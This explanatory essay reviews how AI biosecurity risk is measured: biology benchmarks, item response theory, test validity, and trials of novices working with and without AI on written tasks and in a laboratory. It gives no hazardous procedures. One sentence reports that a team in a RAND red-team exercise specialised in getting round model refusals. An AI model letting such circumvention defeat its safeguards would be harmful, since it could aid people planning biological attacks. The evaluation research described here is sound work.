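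LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers skills that biologists use in ordinary research, such as reading figures, searching papers, working with DNA sequences and troubleshooting protocols. It was not built to measure dangerous abilities. Its protocol section, ProtocolQA, is the best-known test with planted errors. According to Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) in *LABBench2*, their revision of the test, the question writers change one detail of a protocol so that the experiment would clearly fail, describe the failure, and ask which error would cause it.

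Ho and Berg, like Batalis, question how well planted errors represent real ones. They also point out that someone misusing a published protocol could look up the correct version. A newer test, BenchBench-Protocol, avoids invented errors by taking its questions from edits that scientists made to published protocols, according to *K-Bench* (2026). Its answer key is less certain, however, because one scientist may change a step for reasons that another would reject.

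The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, is the most practical of the three. Its 322 questions are about problems in virology experiments, often with images. The writers wanted questions that draw on tacit knowledge and that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. When Ho and Berg wrote, the highest-scoring model was OpenAI's o3, at 43.8 per cent.

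These scores are low partly because of the format. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has five statements and a person judges each one correctly 74 per cent of the time, independently of the others. That person gets the whole question right 22 per cent of the time (0.74 to the fifth power). Someone who judges 85 per cent of statements correctly gets 44 per cent of questions right, so a rise of 11 percentage points in correct judgements doubles the score.

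The expert average is also a reason not to read too much into a model's higher score. The virologists who scored 22 per cent do this work for a living. At the bench they can inspect a culture, repeat a step or ask a colleague, and none of this helps them with a written question. A person and a model with the same score could differ enormously in what they can do in a laboratory. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, lists a related problem called differential item functioning, in which a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. People and language models are an extreme example of two such groups.

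As a written test, the VCT can't measure what Ho and Berg call somatic tacit knowledge, the manual skill that comes from doing experiments, or whether someone could get into a well-equipped laboratory. Its questions also describe the problem, whereas a novice would have to describe it unaided. But Ho and Berg think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of manual skill. Expert virologists don't seem to consider it a much bigger obstacle than others, and some tacit knowledge isn't manual.

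### Guesses, shortcuts and answer formats

Some of the correct answers on a multiple-choice test are guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, its expected score is k + 0.25(1 − k). Zephyr-7B, a small open model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 65.5 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. If it guessed in this way, it knew 54 per cent of the answers.

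But models can do better than random guessing when the options contain clues, such as a correct answer that is longer than the rest. Suppose a model could score 40 per cent from such clues alone. A score of 65.5 per cent would then mean that it knew only 42.5 per cent of the answers.

Evaluators can look for shortcuts by deleting the questions and showing the model only the four options for each. If it still scores well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, something in the options is giving answers away. This check identifies questions that someone should inspect. They may still be useful, because a well-informed model may work out a missing question from its options.

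Open-answer questions remove the answer options and any clues in them. Laurent and colleagues used this format for most of the literature and protocol tasks in LABBench2, and they report that accuracy was 26 to 46 per cent lower than on the original benchmark, depending on the model. The change of format can't account for the whole drop, because they also wrote many new questions, chose longer protocols and made models find some of the information in files or papers.

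One part of LABBench2 is better suited to separating these effects because it has three versions of each task on reading a scientific figure. In the first, the model receives the figure as an image. In the second, it receives the whole paper, and in the third, it has to find the paper itself. If a model does well on the first and badly on the third, it can read the figure but has trouble finding it. An evaluator who saw only the third score might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't read figures.

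Open answers aren't always harder for models. Ho and Berg note that models did better on the VCT when they gave open answers than when they had to select every correct statement. Open answers also need a grader, which is increasingly another language model. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried such a grader at the research institute RAND and concluded that they needed to study its accuracy more rigorously before judging its effectiveness.

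A test's answer format can affect which models score highest. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the open-answer tests of refusal. Format and subject overlap in this sample, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, two virology tests could rank models similarly merely because both are multiple choice.

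### Questions the model has seen before

WMDP and LABBench2 are public, so their questions can end up in models' training data. Researchers call this contamination. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues consider it practically inevitable because training sets are too large to clean thoroughly.

Training on the virology paper behind a question can give a model the knowledge that the test is meant to measure, whereas training on the question and its answer teaches it only which option to choose.

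Private questions can help to tell these apart. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions from WMDP because they contained sensitive information. A model that had memorised the public questions should do worse on the private ones. In 2024, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B each scored about the same on both sets. This result doesn't apply to models trained after WMDP became public, but whoever holds the private questions could repeat the comparison. In LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues instead used some unpublished protocols and asked about obscure database entries that a model is unlikely to have memorised.

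### Saturation and item response theory

In early 2023, models mostly scored below expert level on biology benchmarks. By June 2025, according to Ho and Berg, they had clearly passed the experts on most of the publicly described ones and were approaching full marks. Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, but not the VCT. Anthropic had called the VCT saturated because a model had exceeded the expert average, but Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since a best score of 43.8 per cent leaves plenty of room to measure further improvement.

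It can also remain useful after most of its questions have become too easy. To find out which questions still separate the models, researchers use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, explains the idea simply: some questions are harder than others, and some are better at distinguishing strong test-takers from weak ones. The two-parameter version of the model is:

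P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P(correct) is the probability that a particular model answers a particular question correctly, and exp is the exponential function. The model's ability is θ (theta) and the question's difficulty is b, both on the same scale. When θ equals b, the probability is 50 per cent. The question's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the probability rises with ability. Researchers estimate θ, b and a from a table of which models got which questions right.

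In this invented example, an older model has an ability of 2 and a newer one an ability of 3.

| Question | a | b | Older model correct | Newer model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.5 | −1 | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Hard | 1.5 | 2.5 | 32% | 68% |
| Hard but badly worded | 0.3 | 2.5 | 46% | 54% |
| Far too hard | 1.5 | 6 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Only the second question gives much information about which model is better. The third is just as hard, but its wording makes the answer depend less on ability. Suppose a test has 80 questions like the first and 20 like the second. The older model would average 85.5 per cent and the newer one 93.4 per cent. Someone looking at the averages would see a modest gain on a nearly saturated test, although the newer model's success rate on the hard questions was more than double the older model's.

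The formula needs an adjustment for multiple choice, because it allows the probability of a correct answer to fall to zero. A third parameter, c, sets a floor, which is about 0.25 for four options:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The estimates can also help identify faulty questions. If the estimate of *a* is negative, stronger models do worse on the question than weaker ones, so the answer key may be wrong.

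Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, applied item response theory to biology benchmarks in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They found that many tasks no longer help distinguish between models, but some still do, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks. A benchmark with a high average score can therefore still be useful, but a developer who reports only the average may conceal the most important change.

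The finding does not establish that the danger has increased. Ellison and colleagues describe the difficult tasks as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks", which is a weaker claim than saying that this relevance has been observed. In item response theory, a question counts as difficult if only the most capable models tend to get it right. Answering it might require an experienced virologist's judgement, or just an obscure fact that no one in a laboratory would ever need.

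### Whether a biology test measures biology

Tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) illustrates discriminant validity with mathematics. If scores on one mathematics benchmark agree no more with scores on another than with scores on a history quiz, the results provide no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

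Many capability benchmarks fail that condition. In Desai and colleagues' data, reasoning tests often agreed with knowledge tests as closely as with each other. To check this question by question, they hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them with a simpler item response model, in which every question has the same discrimination. They compared predictions using one ability score per AI model across a pair of benchmarks with predictions using a separate score for each benchmark. For pairs of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

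Some tests agreed more closely with tests of a different trait than with tests of the trait they were meant to measure. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but ranking models by their accuracy on BBQ gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. One BBQ question describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it is bad at reasoning.

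Analysts can find one dominant ability or several in the same benchmark scores, depending on their assumptions. Kearns looked for the abilities behind 19 general language and reasoning tasks using factor analysis, a method of explaining many scores by a few underlying factors. In a standard version of the analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared, and it was correlated with model size. But this result depended on assuming that scores rise with ability in a straight line. With an S-shaped curve instead, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. Kearns's preferred method, which also takes model size into account, predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

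Li and colleagues' work on unlearning is a more direct test of what WMDP measures. They altered Zephyr-7B to remove hazardous knowledge, and its score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, close to guessing. It kept most of its knowledge of college biology, but its score on a basic virology exam fell sharply. These results suggest that WMDP measures something narrower than general biology, but they are weaker evidence that it can distinguish hazardous knowledge from the virology a student might learn.

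If a virology test mainly reflects general ability, a rising score is poor evidence of special progress in virology, and evaluators might learn as much from a general science exam. The rise still isn't necessarily harmless, because a model that has improved at everything may also have become more useful to an attacker.

The correlation between tests also depends on which models are compared. The open models in Desai and colleagues' sample ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Across such a wide range, scores on almost any two tests will correlate to some extent, just as shoe size correlates with reading ability among children of different ages. Developers usually want to compare a few of the strongest models, and the correlation may be much weaker among those.

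### The missing outside outcome

Most benchmark designers do not compare their results with anything outside the test. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. Of these papers, 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, but only 31.2 per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

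Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, though this would often be easy to fix. LABBench2's protocol section has 125 questions, so a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points in either direction. Its section on planning cloning experiments has 14 tasks, which raises the margin to about 26 points, so a developer could easily mistake noise for progress.

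But even a benchmark without any of these faults would not be enough on its own to predict what happens in a laboratory. Suppose that five models score 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 per cent on a perfectly constructed virology test. Novices might complete a laboratory task 5 per cent of the time whichever model they use, or their success rate might rise from 5 per cent with the weakest model to 50 per cent with the strongest. The models' test answers would be the same in both cases, so researchers could not tell the cases apart using any statistic calculated from those answers, including the difficulty of each question and the correlation with other tests.

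Li and colleagues tested whether unlearning that lowers a model's score on the public WMDP questions also lowers its score on 122 withheld questions. Unlearning reduced Yi-34B's score on the public biology questions from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent, and its score on the withheld questions fell to a similar level. This shows that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for more sensitive ones, but the same people wrote both sets in the same format. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the altered model was less useful to anyone trying to do harm, so the experiment does not establish their claim to have shown empirically that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use.

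Analyzing a model's answers is better at refuting a claim than at establishing one. If a model passes a virology test with the questions deleted, that is enough to reject its score as a measure of virology, without a laboratory study. If a test passes such checks, its results can inform a decision even if they don't establish the claim. Ho and Berg concluded that the biological evaluations they reviewed were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop weapons. But they largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to adopt stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the results made the danger plausible.

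Reducing that uncertainty requires evidence from outside the benchmarks. Turner (2026) reviews the field in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, focusing mainly on how far benchmark scores are from an estimate of real-world risk and drawing on work such as trials with human users and studies of DNA-order screening. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, take a step toward such evidence by studying novices who use the models, though the tasks are still done on a computer. Laboratory results would also need to cover many models, because with only three, a written test unrelated to laboratory success would still rank them correctly by chance one time in six.

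## Trials of people solving written tasks with AI help

Researchers can measure uplift on written tasks by giving the same tasks to people with an AI system and people without one. If novices with AI answer 40 per cent of the questions correctly and novices with a search engine answer 38 per cent, the AI has barely helped more than the search engine, even if the model scores 60 per cent by itself. These trials assess only written answers, so they don't test whether the answers would work in a laboratory.

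### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, published a trial in February 2026 that used eight sets of tasks. These included the VCT, LAB-Bench and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in work with human pathogens. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, worked through six of the sets over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding and design tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, and most did a single task. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a VCT question to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology, a design exercise in several parts.

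People in the AI condition could consult several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. People in the other condition had to avoid AI, including the AI summaries Google puts above its search results. Everyone recorded a best guess and a confidence rating every half hour.

Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight sets. They scored 41.3 per cent with AI and 10.4 per cent without it on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and 27.7 per cent and 5.1 per cent on the VCT. Both tests use all-or-nothing marking, which can exaggerate small differences in knowledge, but the AI users were also ahead when Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit. The AI users' scores rose over time on most sets, while the scores of people without AI hardly changed. The AI did more than save time, since people without it did not catch up when they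 spent longer searching.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised accuracy across all the sets from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. These estimates, which they adjusted for variability in the data, are lower than the raw scores on several of the tests.

The paper's abstract describes the novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", although 17 is only about 3.4 times 5. The discrepancy arises because 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong, so the formula is:

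odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is accuracy with AI and p₀ is accuracy without it. An accuracy of 5 per cent means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18 per cent (0.219 ÷ 1.219). Multiplying the accuracy itself by 4.16 would give almost 21 per cent.

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when correct answers are rare, but can be much larger when they are common. If accuracy without AI were 50 per cent, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean 81 per cent with AI, which is only 1.6 times as high. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If accuracy without AI were 5 per cent, that interval would put accuracy with AI between 12 and 27 per cent. AI clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The same ten people supplied the results for six of the eight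 sets. Some participants had experience of testing language models, so novices who rarely use AI might gain less.

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where the experts averaged 31.0 per cent. The experts did better on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 32.5 per cent against the novices' 25.3. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90, so the comparison can't show that AI makes up for years of training.

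The exception was Long-Form Virology, where people with AI scored 53.4 per cent and people without it scored 58.2 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made no difference because they had given everyone the published paper on which the task was based, so participants had to interpret a document instead of finding one. If so, AI may help novices largely by locating and explaining material, and someone who already has the right paper would gain less from it. But only 15 people did this task, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

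The trial also provides some evidence about safeguards, though it is weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They report that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They got this figure by having a language model classify what participants wrote, so it includes anyone who had trouble but didn't mention it. Some tasks, such as those from LAB-Bench, are also ordinary research questions that there is little reason to block.

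### A model's score and its user's score

Novices with AI often did worse than the AI did alone. The table lists the sets for which Zhang and colleagues report both scores in the text, except Long-Form Virology. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions from many fields.

| Set | Novices with AI | Models alone | Novices' score ÷ models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | 0.51 |
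| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) | 0.70 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 1.32 |

Part of the shortfall in the first two rows comes from comparing users with the best model, which the researchers could identify after marking the answers. Participants had to choose a model without knowing which was best. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which compares users with the average model, users and models were level.

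How people used the models probably explains much of the rest. On a written test, a user could paste each question into a strong model, copy the answer and get roughly the model's score. About 80 per cent of participants with AI asked for a direct answer at some point, but 83 per cent also tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Some of those who deferred less presumably asked about only part of a question, or replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

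The shortfall means that evaluators can't infer from a model's solo score how much it helps users. They can't apply a standard correction either, because users got about half of the best model's score on one set of questions and 70 per cent of it on another. The solo score is still useful for ruling out hazardous capabilities, since it roughly indicates what people might achieve on the same questions once they learn to use the model well. A developer that relied on the users' lower score would be assuming that future users will be no more skilful.

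Copying the model's answer works only if someone has already written a complete question. Novices on a real project would have to write the question themselves, so the gap between the model's performance and theirs could be wider.

A user may also add something the model lacks. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI outscored the best model. But the study used only 18 of the exam's questions, and the researchers stopped collecting data early because a few participants found exam questions posted online in full. The result is therefore weak evidence that people improved on the models' reasoning.

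Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. When they said they were 100 per cent sure, those with AI averaged about 45 per cent accuracy and those without it about 35 per cent. Someone attempting real laboratory work might spend weeks acting on a confident mistake that would lose them a mark in a test. Scale Labs concludes in its own summary of the study that a model's capability does not determine risk by itself and that evaluators need more interactive tests.

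### Trials of written plans

Some trials ask people to write a plan instead of answering set questions. This is more like a real project because participants have to decide what they need to know. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that research on uplift in biology has generally relied on hypothetical exercises of this kind.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early trial in which teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. RAND, which published the study, reported that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

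According to AI CERTs, a training company that summarised the results, judges rated the plans on a nine-point scale of viability, and teams with AI averaged 0.22 points lower than teams without it. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 64 per cent of the time. AI may still have had an effect that the study missed, because a study with few teams can detect only large differences. The models refused some requests, and the highest-scoring team specialised in getting round refusals. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a forum post about the study, says the people who ran it wanted future tests to include more models and more researchers.

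OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reports a larger trial from the same year, in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. Graders scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts' average rose more than the students', although many people expect novices to gain most from AI.

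By mid-2025, few developers were running such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an online essay, reports a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4. If the internet-only group scored the 25 per cent that Ho and Berg mention, the group with Claude scored about 63 per cent. But a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain a mistake that would make it fail.

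Anthropic counted such mistakes separately when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, in April 2026. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already in the scientific literature. The marking scheme included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The trial had the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Six people had only the internet, twelve also had Mythos Preview, and the model worked alone in five runs.

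People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than people with only the internet, but their protocols still averaged 4.3 critical failures. The model alone averaged 4.0. That difference means little with so few protocols, but there is no sign that the biologists improved on the model's work. Ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The newer model's users scored better, but no one in either group wrote a protocol that would have worked as written, because even the best had two critical failures. A skilled user might find and correct those failures in the lab, which a written trial can't measure. Anthropic adds that the procedure would be difficult to carry out even with a perfect protocol.

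Trials this small can also produce misleading comparisons between models. People using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people using its successor, Opus 4.6. But each group had only ten people, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours while the Opus 4.6 group had three, so this is poor evidence that Opus 4.6 was less helpful.

In June 2026, Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled at using language models to help them get more out of Claude Mythos 5. Six pairs spent 16 hours planning how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But no pair worked without the model to test that estimate, so the exercise can't measure uplift.

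When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. With only five or six pairs in each exercise, one unusually good submission could change which group did better. The two results suggest that general biologists with expert help in using the model can come close to specialists on a written plan, but they don't show that a novice working alone could do the same.

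Plans for causing harm were also unreliable when skilled people wrote them with AI help. In another trial of Mythos 5, five teams wrote plans for a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. In a smaller chemistry trial, seven chemists using the model did significantly better than three with only the internet, but their plans still relied on untested physical assumptions and on production steps that the model couldn't scale up.

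Such trials also take time and expert labour. MCNAIR warns that tests that rely on expert judgement may become impractical or outdated as models advance, and calls for developers to build new automated tests. Such tests would be faster, but without human users they would bring back the problem of predicting a user's success from a model's score.

The people who most need a model's help may be the least able to notice its mistakes. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found errors of scale and figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others included them in their plans. An expert grader finds such errors after a written trial, but novices in a laboratory have to find them on their own, as the 153 participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had to.

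## Trials of people working in a physical laboratory

Those 153 novices worked for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, summarises it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Participants had to produce physical things, such as living cells or a harmless virus, so they got no credit for answers that only sounded right.

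### Eight weeks with a goal and no instructions

According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers call the middle three tasks the core sequence because they model the essential steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and couldn't replicate by itself. The researchers supplied the DNA for it, so participants didn't use what they had made in the cloning task.

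Participants knew what they had to produce but not how to make it. They received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory work. They had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could repeat a task as often as time allowed.

Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They averaged about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning scaled to a mean of 100, and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions.

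An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so those classifiers can't explain a poor result. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

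The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, funded the trial together with Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, and employees of several AI companies helped with the design. The researchers state that the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered their main outcome before the trial began, which would have made it hard to switch to a more convenient one afterwards.

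### The results

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A one-sided test for a benefit from AI gave a p-value of 0.759.

The table combines the success rates in Active Site's summary with the p-values in the paper.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
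| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent succeeded with AI and 62.5 per cent without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But the researchers compared the groups on several tasks, so one result at this level could easily be due to chance. They did not adjust for the number of tests because they thought doing so would be too conservative.

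The people who completed the core sequence were probably unusual. Participants could attempt the virus only after they had succeeded with the cells, so everyone who produced a virus had passed at least two of the three core tasks. If success at cloning were unrelated to success with the virus, about 3 per cent of the AI group and 2 per cent of the internet group would have managed both. The actual figures were higher in both groups, which suggests that people who could do one hard task were more likely to succeed at the other.

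Previous experience in biology made no clear difference to who succeeded in growing cells, but people with higher reasoning scores did better. Risk estimates should account for such differences, because a few capable people might do more harm than many more average ones.

### How much a null result rules out

The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit because so few people finished. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8 per cent of people without AI and 40.4 per cent of people with AI would complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. Only nine people finished, so a different result for one or two of them could have changed which group did better.

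Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. The researchers used the internet group's success rate to calculate that the trial had 36 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which is a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12.4 per cent. If AI had almost doubled the success rate in this way, the trial would still have had a nearly two in three chance of missing the effect. The power was 73 per cent for an odds ratio of 3, which is a rise to about 17.5 per cent. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant result.

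In the main result, people with AI completed the core sequence 0.79 times as often as people without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This counts against a fivefold improvement, the level at which Anthropic set a warning threshold for one of its written trials, because five is far outside that interval.

To use more of the data, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated that people with AI would succeed 1.42 times as often at a typical task. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval), and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI gives any benefit. The researchers decided on this analysis after low completion rates had weakened their main one,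 so it deserves less weight than a planned result. It is still the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit.

Novices in the trial of written biology tasks, which used models from the same year, were more than three times as accurate with AI. The laboratory results differ partly because 55 per cent of people could grow cells without AI, so even a perfect score with AI would be only 1.8 times as high. Cloning left plenty of room for improvement, but the confidence interval has an upper limit of 1.7, so a threefold gain is very unlikely. For producing a virus, the upper limit is 3.3, so a threefold gain remains possible.

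### Getting further without finishing

A participant who almost finishes a task and one who never starts both count as failures, so the researchers divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps and recorded how far everyone got. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the steps, all except the final one in cloning. Active Site counts the steps differently in its summary and reports that the AI group was ahead on 16 out of 17.

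These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because anyone who completes the fourth step of a task has already completed the first three. A group that does better on the early steps will therefore tend to lead on later ones too. The researchers also analysed how far each person got in each task, which avoids counting the same lead repeatedly. They estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

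Some steps required very little skill. Participants could complete one step by requesting materials, even the wrong ones. In the cloning task, people with AI made their first request sooner than people without it, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

Whether partial progress matters depends on what participants would have done with more time. Some might have finished in another month, in which case the trial was too short to show a real benefit. Others may have reached a step they would never have completed, and AI only got them there sooner. An attacker with a year to practise, or with a more skilled accomplice for the last step, might benefit from help that did not change these participants' final results.

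### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. The table gives the median predictions for the core sequence. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

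| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups overestimated how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, even though they knew the work best. But they expected a smaller relative benefit from AI than the other groups, and their two medians imply a ratio of 1.3, close to the estimate of 1.42 from the combined tasks. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

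The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not be the only reason for the change.

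Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which people were five times as likely to succeed with AI (25 per cent) as without it (5 per cent). Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak roughly doubled, to 0.7 per cent. But most did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.

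### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

An earlier, much smaller pilot had suggested that AI could help novices more. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a laboratory bench tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The task took about three days, and participants who failed could try once more.

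Three of the five people in the AI group finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After the second attempt, four people in the AI group and three in the internet group had finished. The researchers then tested the samples for the protein and found it in three from the AI group and two from the internet group. Even the difference after the first attempt is weak evidence that AI helped, because if AI had no effect, random assignment would put at least three of the four successful people in the AI group about 26 per cent of the time.

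The researchers also helped participants who got stuck. Expert help in both groups can hide a difference that would have appeared if everyone had worked alone. AI also had little room to improve results because people without it could mostly manage the task. The Los Alamos team concluded that a good test task is one that almost nobody can complete without AI. The later trial shows that a task can also be too hard, so that almost nobody can complete it even with AI.

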